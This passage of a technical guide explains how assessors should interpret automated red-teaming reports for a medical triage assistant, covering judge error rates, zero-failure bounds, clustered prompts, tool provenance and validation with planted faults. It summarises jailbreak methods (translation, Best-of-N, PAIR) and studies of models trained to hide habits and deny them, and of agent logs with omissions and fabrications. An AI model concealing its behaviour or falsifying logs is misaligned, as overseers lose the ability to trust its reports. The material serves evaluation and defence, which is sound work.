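Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally unsafe systems can get different scores. Both systems fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the expected attack success rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures fit a judge that catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, but catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless replies. A provider that reports only that its judge is "80% accurate" therefore has not given the assessor enough information to interpret the attack success rate.

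An assessor who knows both error rates can turn the formula round:

h = (attack success rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For category B, this gives (0.05 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), or about 1.3%, which is about seven real disclosures in 520 replies. The judge would have flagged five or six of them and missed one or two, and its other 20 or so flags would be false alarms.

The correction is fragile, because the judge's false positive rate is almost as large as the rate it is meant to correct. A small change in it changes the answer completely:

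| Judge's false positive rate | Corrected harm rate in category B |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.8% |
| 3% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 0% |
| 6% | Below zero |

An estimated harm rate can fall below zero, which is impossible for the true rate. This can happen by chance, or because the provider measured the judge's errors on replies unlike those in the run.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and provides a confidence interval for it. If the 80% and 4% were known exactly, the paper's formula would put category B's harm rate between zero and about 4%, with 95% confidence. That range reflects only the uncertainty from the limited number of prompts.

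In practice, somebody has to estimate the error rates from a sample of human-labelled replies. The estimated true positive rate is the share of human-confirmed failures that the judge also flagged, and the estimated false positive rate is the share of human-confirmed harmless replies that it flagged. Sampling adds uncertainty, so with 100 replies of each kind, the top of the range for category B rises to about 6%. With 1,000 harmless replies and 100 failures, it falls to just under 5%. Labelling extra harmless replies helps here because nearly all the replies in the run are harmless, so the false positive rate has the larger effect. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten of each kind, to decide which kind to label more of.

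Finding 100 real failures may be harder than labelling them if the assistant seldom fails. The provider could take examples from an earlier, weaker version or write them by hand, but the judge might make different mistakes on those. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one labelled sample for several models assumes the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell failures from harmless replies, because TPR − FPR is then close to zero.

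A much simpler check for category B is to read the 26 flagged replies and compare them with the patient database. This would show how many of the flags are real disclosures. To find any that the judge missed, somebody would also have to read a sample of the other 494 replies.

### Published error rates for judges

A provider without a labelled sample may instead cite published figures for its judge. Those figures vary widely, partly because researchers tested the judges on different material.

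*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The strongest, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The second set was harder because it left out plain refusals. On that set, the judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the replies it flagged as successful jailbreaks were not. The developers of JADES also built the first set, which may have favoured their judge, and both sets are in English only.

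Timm and colleagues checked their own judge, which combines three automated scores, against 600 human-labelled replies. The judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. Its miss rate ranged from 11.4% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology, so the invented triage judge's 20% is not unusually high. The variation between fields is a good reason not to apply one field's error rate to another, least of all to medicine. The human labellers were red-teaming specialists, not subject experts.

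In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) attacked models and collected 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers rated 5,205 of them harmless. Four other automated judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. The judge JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on one model's replies, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using several judges did not reliably fix the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

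These results are less contradictory than they look. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only replies that a judge had already flagged, which excludes the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right. Their figures are therefore not error rates for a whole run, but they do show that an unchecked flag may be weak evidence that an attack succeeded.

False positives inflate the success rate most under best-of-many counting. If a system never fails but the judge wrongly flags 4% of its harmless replies, and those errors are independent, the tool will report success on about a third of the goals after ten attempts at each, and on 87% after 50. Schwinn and colleagues saw this effect with the Best-of-N attack, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they corrected for false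 positives.

Judges that apply simple rules are the riskiest. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three models and translated the replies back. A judge that looked only for phrases of refusal counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful. A trained classifier counted 62.7%, and a language model working from written criteria counted 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. On the science-fiction attacks, the language model counted 37.3% as successful and the classifier counted none, so the language model was not simply the strictest judge. Most of garak's built-in judges are rule-based, so an assessor reading a garak report should find out early which judge produced the rate.

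### Questions for the provider

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. They add that errors of this kind are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs. The assessor should therefore check the provider's answers to these questions against the full log:

1. What is the written definition of a failure, and who with knowledge of the subject approved it? For category A, that person should be a clinician or pharmacist.
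2. Is the rate a share of replies, prompts or goals? If it is a share of goals, how did the provider group the prompts into goals?
3. How many attempts did the tool make at each goal, and did it stop after the first success? If it collected several replies, which of them did the judge see?
4. How did the provider choose the attack goals, and did anyone check that a bad answer to each prompt would cause harm?
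5. What rate do the same requests produce without any attack, given the same number of attempts and the same settings?
6. What are the judge's true and false positive rates on replies from this assistant, separately for each category? How many human-labelled replies is each figure based on, and did the sample include replies that the judge had not flagged?
7. Did the same judge also guide the attacks while they were running? If so, the attacks may have learned to fool the judge, and a different judge should score the final replies.
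8. Does the threshold in the test plan use the same definition of failure, the same counting rule and the same judge as the reported rate?

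## Calculate how much a clean result proves

In category A of the triage report, the judge flagged none of 520 replies. A clean result like this, meaning a test run in which the tool recorded no failure, puts a ceiling on the harm rate that an assessor can calculate by hand. It does not establish that the assistant never gives unsafe dosage advice. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write, "Zero is not a rate", and point out that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra gives 0.0% for attempts to get round an automatic review.

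### The rule of three

The usual error bars can't show how much a clean result proves, because they shrink as the observed failure rate approaches zero and vanish at zero, even if the test had only 20 questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives this as one reason to use other methods for small tests.

A better method starts from the chance of a clean result. If each trial fails with probability h and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials pass is

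(1 − h)ⁿ

The higher the harm rate, the less likely a clean result. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no failures only about once in 23,000 tries, as *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating counts from samples, calculates. The conventional upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − h)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − h) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

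For small h, ln(1 − h) is very close to −h, so

h ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of keyhole operations.

For 520 trials with no failures, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one failure in 174 trials. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%.

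Reports can give different bounds for the same clean result. *SignalCount* uses a 10% chance instead of 5%, which would give 0.44% here. Software that prints a two-sided 95% interval would give 0.71%, because half of the 5% goes to the other end of the interval. An assessor should check which convention the provider used before comparing the figure with a threshold.

The bound also leaves out what the assessor knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should state their prior information openly instead of relying on a 95% bound in an effort to be conservative. If an earlier version of the triage assistant gave dangerous doses, an assessor has reason to be more suspicious than the 0.57% bound alone would justify.

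The limit rises further because the triage judge catches only 80% of true failures. The 0.57% applies to the rate of flagged replies, so the limit on the harm rate is 0.57% divided by 0.8, or about 0.72%. This assumes the 80% is exact. If the judge caught only 60%, the limit would be 0.96%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) omits margins of error because its judge makes more mistakes than the designers wanted, and the margins would have reflected only sampling variation.

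### Families of similar prompts

The calculation so far assumes independent trials, but the 520 prompts are 52 families of ten variants. If the assistant handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the other nine safely too, so each extra variant adds less information. Survey statisticians allow for this with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, an example Kaur also uses, the design effect is 1.9. Dividing 520 by 1.9 gives about 274 effective trials, which raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 1.1%.

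This is an approximation because the design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an average, which is not quite the same as its effect on the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for the bound itself. In that model each family has its own failure rate, and the rates vary from family to family. For the triage report it gives 0.82%, so the shortcut is too pessimistic in this case. The choice of correlation matters more than the choice of method:

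| Correlation within families | Effective trials | Upper bound from effective trials | Upper bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% | 0.82% |
| 0.26 | 156 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 57 | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

These bounds do not yet allow for the judge's misses.

A correlation of 0.1 may be optimistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, measured 0.26 among answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers gave only about as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, found correlations of about 0.9 among questions built from the same rule. Neither study involved attacks on a medical assistant, so the correlation there could be different.

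The provider cannot estimate the correlation from a clean run, because the run contains no failures to check for clustering. The provider would need results from an earlier version that failed, or it could assume a cautious value and say so.

### How far a clean result should change an opinion

An upper bound does not tell an assessor how much to change their mind. Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the result under two hypotheses. Suppose that the harm rate is either an unacceptable h₁ or an acceptable h₀. For a clean result,

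likelihood ratio = [(1 − h₁) / (1 − h₀)]ⁿ

The assessor multiplies the prior odds that the system is unacceptable by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to zero is strong evidence of safety. With 520 independent trials and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. An assessor who started at 50% for the unacceptable hypothesis should move only to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the same assessor should move to 7%.

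The formula can also be solved for the number of trials needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − h₁) / (1 − h₀)]

Kaur derives τ = 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to delay approval unnecessarily, and O is the prior odds that the system is unsafe. A regulator who considers unsafe approval 100 times worse than delay and starts from even odds needs a ratio of 0.01.

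The next table gives Kaur's requirements, assuming the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate. Every trial must be independent and every result must be clean.

| Claim | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of unacceptable risk fall twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
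| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

"False certification" here means the chance that a system with the stated harm rate produces a clean result. This differs from the chance that a certified system is unsafe, which also depends on how many of the systems providers submit are unsafe.

The number of prompts needed depends on the assumed acceptable rate. With an unacceptable rate of 0.1%, a tenfold fall takes 4,602 prompts if the acceptable rate is half that, but about 2,300 if it is close to zero. The provider should therefore state both rates.

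Suppose the triage provider's test plan had set a limit of one unsafe dosage reply per thousand attacks. An assistant that failed at exactly that rate would pass 520 independent trials 59% of the time, even with a perfect judge. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 independent prompts, or 3,744 with a judge that catches 80% of failures. If the prompts still came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the provider would need between 5,400 and 7,100 of them, depending on the method. Writing new families is harder than generating variants, but each prompt then provides more evidence.

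### One failure against a clean run

Kaur finds that whether one failure outweighs any number of clean replies depends on the harm rate in question. If the unacceptable rate is about 0.13% and the acceptable rate is half that, a clean run of 520 independent trials is as strong evidence for the acceptable rate as a run with exactly one failure is for the unacceptable rate.

For rarer harms, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean run. At 0.1%, one failure in 520 trials multiplies the odds of unacceptable risk by 1.54, while a clean run divides them by 1.3. At 0.001%, a single failure almost doubles the odds, while a clean run changes them by less than 1%.

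A clean run is stronger evidence when the harm is more common, by a factor of 1.4 at a rate of 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 trials, so even a run with one failure favours the safer hypothesis, though a clean run favours it more. Kaur's comparison therefore does not justify a provider using a clean run to cancel out a failure found elsewhere.

The comparison also applies only to failure rates. If the requirement is that a failure must never happen, one confirmed case is enough to refuse the certificate, whatever the likelihood ratio.

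### Adaptive campaigns

Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because each prompt is based on the last reply and so the prompts are not independent. Counting every message as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no memory of the first. After one clean campaign, the upper bound on the chance that the next will succeed is 95%, and after five it is still 45%.

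A few campaigns can nevertheless be strong evidence if they reliably distinguish unsafe systems from safe ones. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for n clean campaigns is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result is one ninth as likely for an unsafe system as for an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). An assessor who started at a 50% chance that the system was unsafe should lower it to 10% after one clean campaign. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean, independent prompts to provide the same evidence if unsafe systems responded harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%.

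If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, one clean campaign gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and the assessor's estimate of the probability that the system is unsafe falls only from 50% to 40%. Five clean campaigns bring it to 12%, which is still weaker evidence than one campaign of the better kind. Both kinds succeed against 90% of unsafe systems, so a provider who advertises only that figure leaves out the success rate against acceptable systems, which the assessor needs most. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real tools.

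To estimate q₁, the provider needs a positive control, a system known to have the fault. For category A, this could be a copy of the triage assistant with its dosage safeguards removed. If the campaign finds unsafe advice in nine of ten separate runs, the estimate is 90%, but with so few runs the true figure could plausibly be as low as 61%. In that case, with q₀ still at 10%, a clean campaign would reduce the odds by a factor of 2.3 instead of nine.

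Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Where none exists, Kaur suggests assuming a high q₀, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence. If the target detects that it is being tested, it may behave better than the positive control did, making a clean result weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Fixed tests need positive controls as well. If the 520 dosage prompts also produced no flags when run on the assistant without safeguards, the clean result in category A would be worthless.

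### Older test suites and published results

Kaur applied the formulas to eight widely used test suites, several from 2023 and 2024. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the harm rate is 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed when it is 0.1%. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so the calculations for 520 independent trials apply to it.

Comparing two systems takes more data. It would take about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting that one system failed 1% of the time and another 0.5%. None of the eight suites had an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and AdvBench had a 23% chance.

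The audit used only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed the harm rates, so it does not rank the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things. For example, XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often.

Even a suite of the right size is hard to use if the report leaves out the unit of analysis. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported in its 2023 model card for Claude 2 that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not give the number of harmful responses. Users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the card.

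Tests have grown since that example. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes how another model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. An assessor would need to know how many distinct scenarios those sessions covered before calculating a bound.

### Weak points in the argument

Kaur's mathematics is elementary, as the paper acknowledges, and anyone can check it with a calculator. Its assumptions are more open to challenge.

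The required numbers of prompts depend on assumed harm rates, but the upper bound does not. Kaur calls the rates chosen in the paper "defensible rather than authoritative", because developers have published few estimates for leading models. For the triage assistant, the threshold in the test plan is a better starting point, because the assessor can ask whether patients could tolerate that rate.

The families may not be independent of each other either. If one employee or one attacker model produced all 52, they may all omit the same kind of attack. The correlation within families would not reveal that omission, and no formula can correct for it.

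The most serious gap is between test prompts and real use. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The 0.57% bound is an estimate for the wider population, and it is valid only if the 520 prompts can be treated as a random sample from it. But the provider chose the prompts, and patients may ask different things. Without an argument that the prompts represent what patients will ask, a clean test doesn't set an upper limit on the harm rate in real use.

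Kaur tried to measure this gap by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This does not show that the test prompts differ from real attacks, because most of those users were not attacking anything. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

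Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, and APIsec sells automated attack testing for applications and AI agents. The paper concludes that testers should design more discriminating attacks instead of enlarging fixed benchmarks, which suits the company. This commercial interest does not affect the formulas, but it is a reason to ask for measured values of q₁ and q₀ from any vendor that relies on the argument for adaptive campaigns.

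### Harms too rare to test for

Very rare failures matter when enough people use a system. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million failure rate would produce about one harmful reply a day if it received a million queries a day.

They also sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When asked once and set to always pick the most likely next word, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. Olmo 3 7B had the lowest rate after 10,000 replies, at 18%. The judge was also a model, so it may have wrongly marked some replies as harmful.

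Kaur assumes that no evaluator can run more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that assumption, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about one in 72,000. A tool can send far more than 100,000 prompts in a weekend, but devising that many unrelated attacks is much harder.

Researchers are looking for cheaper ways to estimate rare failures:

- Angell and colleagues sample replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correct for how much likelier it is to produce them. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.
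- Reichherzer and colleagues reverse and exaggerate the effect of a model's safety training until failures become common, then extrapolate back. With about 1,000 labelled replies they estimated rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. They tested only versions of one small model, on short pieces of code.
- Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each prompt's chance of causing a failure and project how large the highest chances would be among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. They assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution.

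These methods are promising, but a notified body could not readily apply them to the triage assistant. The first two require the model's token probabilities, and Angell and colleagues also alter its internal activity. A provider that rents its model may have access to neither. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

For harms that are both rare and severe, Kaur would have the provider state that clean results cannot certify the category and name the other evidence it relies on. For unsafe doses, this could be a conventional program that compares every dose with a table approved by pharmacists and blocks anything above the limit. Engineers can test such a program against every entry in the table, whereas they cannot test the assistant on every conversation a patient might have. They would also have to show that the program recognises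 a dose however the assistant words it. For patient records, the best evidence is probably a database that blocks access to other patients' files whatever the model requests.

The assessor can also ask for a clinician review, a limited release and monitoring after sale. Kaur mentions other possible sources of evidence, including structured expert judgement and studies of a model's internal workings, but does not calculate how much any of them could provide.

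### What the report should state

Missing details can make a result impossible to assess, even if it is true. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 claims about compressed models and could not assess five of them. Four lacked a sample size, a baseline or usable numbers. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from leading AI developers from 2023 to 2025 and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine described how results within a group of prompts were related.

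Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields for each category of harm. An assessor could begin with the following, filled in here for category A:

| Field | Category A of the triage report |
|---|---|
| Harm and written definition of a failure | Unsafe dosage advice; no definition given |
| Test procedure | Fixed list of single messages |
| Unit of a trial | One prompt with one reply |
| Trials and failures, counted in that unit | 520 and 0 |
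| Groups of related prompts | 52 families of ten |
| Correlation within groups, and its source | Missing; 0.1 assumed |
| Exact 95% upper bound, one-sided | 0.57% |
| Upper bound adjusted for groups | 0.82% |
| Upper bound adjusted for groups and judge | 1.0% |
| Threshold, and the date the provider set it | Missing |
| Unacceptable and acceptable rates, with the likelihood ratio | Missing |
| Success rate against a positive control | Missing |
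| Success rate against an acceptable system | Missing |
| Comparison of test prompts with expected use | Missing |
| Claim the result supports | Harm rate below about 1% for attacks like these, if the assumed correlation and judge error rate are right |

The provider can supply some of the missing entries from its own records, but it needs new test runs to measure the two success rates. It would also have to set a threshold and test again with new prompts, because a threshold chosen now would come too late for this result.

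## Establish what the tool is and whether it works

If the triage report identifies the tool only by name, release number and date, the assessor cannot tell which attacks the tool sent or which judge scored the replies, and has no evidence that the tool can find unsafe dosage advice. The provider must therefore supply the tool's provenance, a record of its parts, where each came from, and the version and configuration in which the tool ran. The provider must also validate the tool by showing that this combination of parts finds known faults.

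### What the provider has to identify

| Item | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Release number and a hash of the code | Bugs and local edits stay hidden |
| Attack library | Version, date and a hash of the prompt list | Nobody can tell which attacks the system faced |
| Attacker model | Name, exact version and instructions | A weak attacker, or one that refused to attack, can produce a clean result |
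| Judge | Model, exact version, prompt and cut-off score | Published error rates may belong to a different judge |
| Settings | Attempts, temperature, random seed, length of conversations, stopping rule | The rate cannot be compared with a threshold or an earlier run |
| Target | Version, system prompt, filters and connected databases | The result may describe a different product |
| Transcripts | Every prompt and reply, including errors and unflagged replies | Missed failures and broken connections look like safe behaviour |

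The AI Act does not list these items, but a notified body can ask for them as further evidence.

A release number doesn't reliably identify a tool, because anyone can edit open-source code. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, changes whenever the file is edited, so the assessor can use it to check whether the provider ran the published version. Small differences in code can substantially change test results. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolbox whose developers corrected how existing tools split text into tokens, the fragments a model reads, and how they mark the end of a turn. On some models, these corrections raised the attack success rate by up to 28% with the same model, prompts and attack method. An uncorrected tool would have made those models look safer than they were.

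A report that names only the judge's scoring criteria does not fully identify the judge, because the judge also includes the language model that applies them. Nguyen and colleagues scored replies with the published criteria of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, but used a different language model to apply them. They point out that the accuracy checks on the original judge therefore do not show that theirs is accurate. A provider that writes "StrongREJECT judge" in its report could mean either judge.

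Hosted models are harder to identify because the company running one can change it without changing its name. *AEX* (2026) cites audits in which many hosted models gave replies that differed statistically from those of the reference model, and some services supplied a different model from the one they named. Either problem can affect the attacker, the judge and the target. Even if a model stays the same, its input may change over time. *AdversariaLLM* warns that some chat templates, which turn a conversation into the text a model reads, insert the current date. The toolbox therefore stores everything it sends to the model, including the hidden parts.

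### The attacker's instructions

Somebody has to write the instructions that an attacker model works from. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others never explained what counted as a harmful reply.

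They then tested whether such differences affect the results. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers, including some by Anthropic and Meta. A language model rewrote each set for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version said only "physical harm", the next specified loss of life, and the narrowest concerned instructions for making a named poison.

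An attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each of the 45 resulting sets and refined them with PAIR, a method that revises a prompt based on the target's reply. The targets were five open models, three from Mistral and two from the GLM family. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. The attacker, its settings and the judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, stayed the same throughout.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
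|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without definitions of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The differences are larger for some individual targets and harms. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named the harm broadly and 5.1% when they specified loss of life. For psychological harm, however, the most specific instructions worked best. Feffer and colleagues suggest that detail helps the attacker focus, but can also direct it towards the requests that the target is most likely to refuse.

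Their evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than their evidence on detail. Each of the five original sets either had examples or did not, so the gap between 21.7% and 14.4% may reflect other differences between the sets. They also conclude that instruction choices account for nearly as much of the variation as the choice of target. But they count the kind of harm as an instruction choice, and choosing it means deciding what to look for as well as how to ask for it. Their full statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in results. The main patterns did reappear when they used a leading proprietary model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

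The exact percentages will not transfer to a medical assistant, but the study is good evidence that the same tool can report quite different rates for the same target after someone rewrites a paragraph. The settings are therefore part of the tool being assessed. GLM-4.7-Flash refused to write attacks when its reasoning mode was on, which could have spoiled the experiment, so the researchers switched that mode off. A provider that overlooked such refusals might report a clean result from a tool that had made few attacks.

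For the triage assistant, the provider should freeze the whole configuration before the run and name it in the test plan. The fixed list of 520 prompts in category A needed no attacker model during the run, but the file should still include the instructions used to choose or generate those prompts. The clinician's definition of an unsafe dose belongs in the judge's criteria. If the provider also gives that definition to an attacker model, it should check whether the attacks become weaker.

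Official guidance only partly covers how to establish what an automated red-teaming tool is and whether it works. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to record each change they make while refining a test, why they made it and how it affected the results, and to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. This advice suits red teaming well, although the document puts red-team testing outside its scope.

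### What a signed log proves

When a run ends, the provider can calculate a hash of the full log and deposit that hash with the notified body. If the provider later submits the log, the assessor recalculates the hash, and a match shows that nobody has altered the log since the deposit. A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the log. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so a later deletion or edit breaks the chain.

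The protection starts only once an entry exists. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented case in which an AI agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail server shows four. Anyone who controls the whole log can also rebuild the chain from the start, unless an outsider holds an earlier hash. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications planted in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

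If the triage provider ran the category A test three times and filed only the clean run, the log of that run would still pass verification. But if the provider rents its language model, the supplier's usage records should show at least 1,560 requests instead of 520. The assessor can ask for those records, which the people who wrote the log do not control.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that existing systems for signing software tie a program to the process that built it, but not a reported number to the computation that produced it. The provider could run a properly signed copy of garak and then type a different percentage into the report.

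*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that lets outsiders confirm that specific test code produced a given result on a given model, without seeing the model or the questions. The test runs inside a sealed area of a processor, which signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, test code and data. Outsiders still have to trust the hardware maker. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and ran about a hundred times more slowly. Schnabl and colleagues expect much lower costs on graphics processors that support the method.

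None of these techniques can show that the test was any good. The hashes would still match if half of the 520 dosage prompts were harmless, or if the judge could not recognise an overdose.

### Testing the tool on known faults

The direct way to validate a tool is to plant known faults and count how many it finds. The provider makes copies of the triage assistant, each with one fault. One might give children the adult dose, another might ignore kidney disease, and a third might obey a user who claims to be a nurse. The tool then runs on every copy without special preparation.

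In the triage report, the judge catches 80% of unsafe replies, but that figure doesn't measure whether the 52 families of attack would provoke such replies. Srivastava and colleagues note that the usual classifier measures can also describe the red-team exercise itself. The most important are recall, the share of real faults found, and precision, the share of alarms that are real.

The tool also needs to be tested on repaired copies, because a tool that flags everything will find every fault. Such a tool can still get a respectable score. Zhao ran a public benchmark for detecting AI agents with more permissions than their task needs. A set of rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while a rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601.

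*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) found the same problem in language models that checked financial code for errors. Three models found every planted error, but their false alarm rates on 48 clean samples ranged from zero to 79%. Rewording one model's prompt cut its false alarms from 20.8% to zero, and it caught as many planted errors as before. This is another reason to treat the judge's prompt as part of the instrument.

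Tools that use language models can also give different results each time they run. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding security holes in web applications, shows a practical way to handle this. The researchers ran the tool on the vulnerable and repaired versions of each application. For eight of the applications, they ran the test five times and calculated how often a single run found the fault, how often at least one of the five did, and how often all five did.

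Suppose the triage provider tests 20 faulty copies in this way. The tool finds eight of the faults every time, four of them never, and the other eight about half the time. The tool could truthfully be advertised as finding 80% of the faults, because it found 16 of the 20 at least once, but a single run finds only 60% on average. If the provider ran the tool once on the real assistant, the assessor should use the 60% figure.

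How researchers plant a fault also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as inventing citations or always flattering the user, and trained them not to confess. A language-model agent then tried to identify each version's habit, making 16 attempts per version with each of 13 sets of tools.

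With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best added tool, in which a second model generated many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools lowered the agent's success rate, partly because it followed false leads. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the habit from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

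Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that validating a tool on only one kind of altered model can give false confidence. The triage provider should therefore plant the same dosage fault in several ways, for instance by changing the system prompt, retraining the model on bad examples and corrupting its dosage table. The success rates in the study are weak evidence about false alarms, because the agent made ten guesses each time and needed only one to be right.

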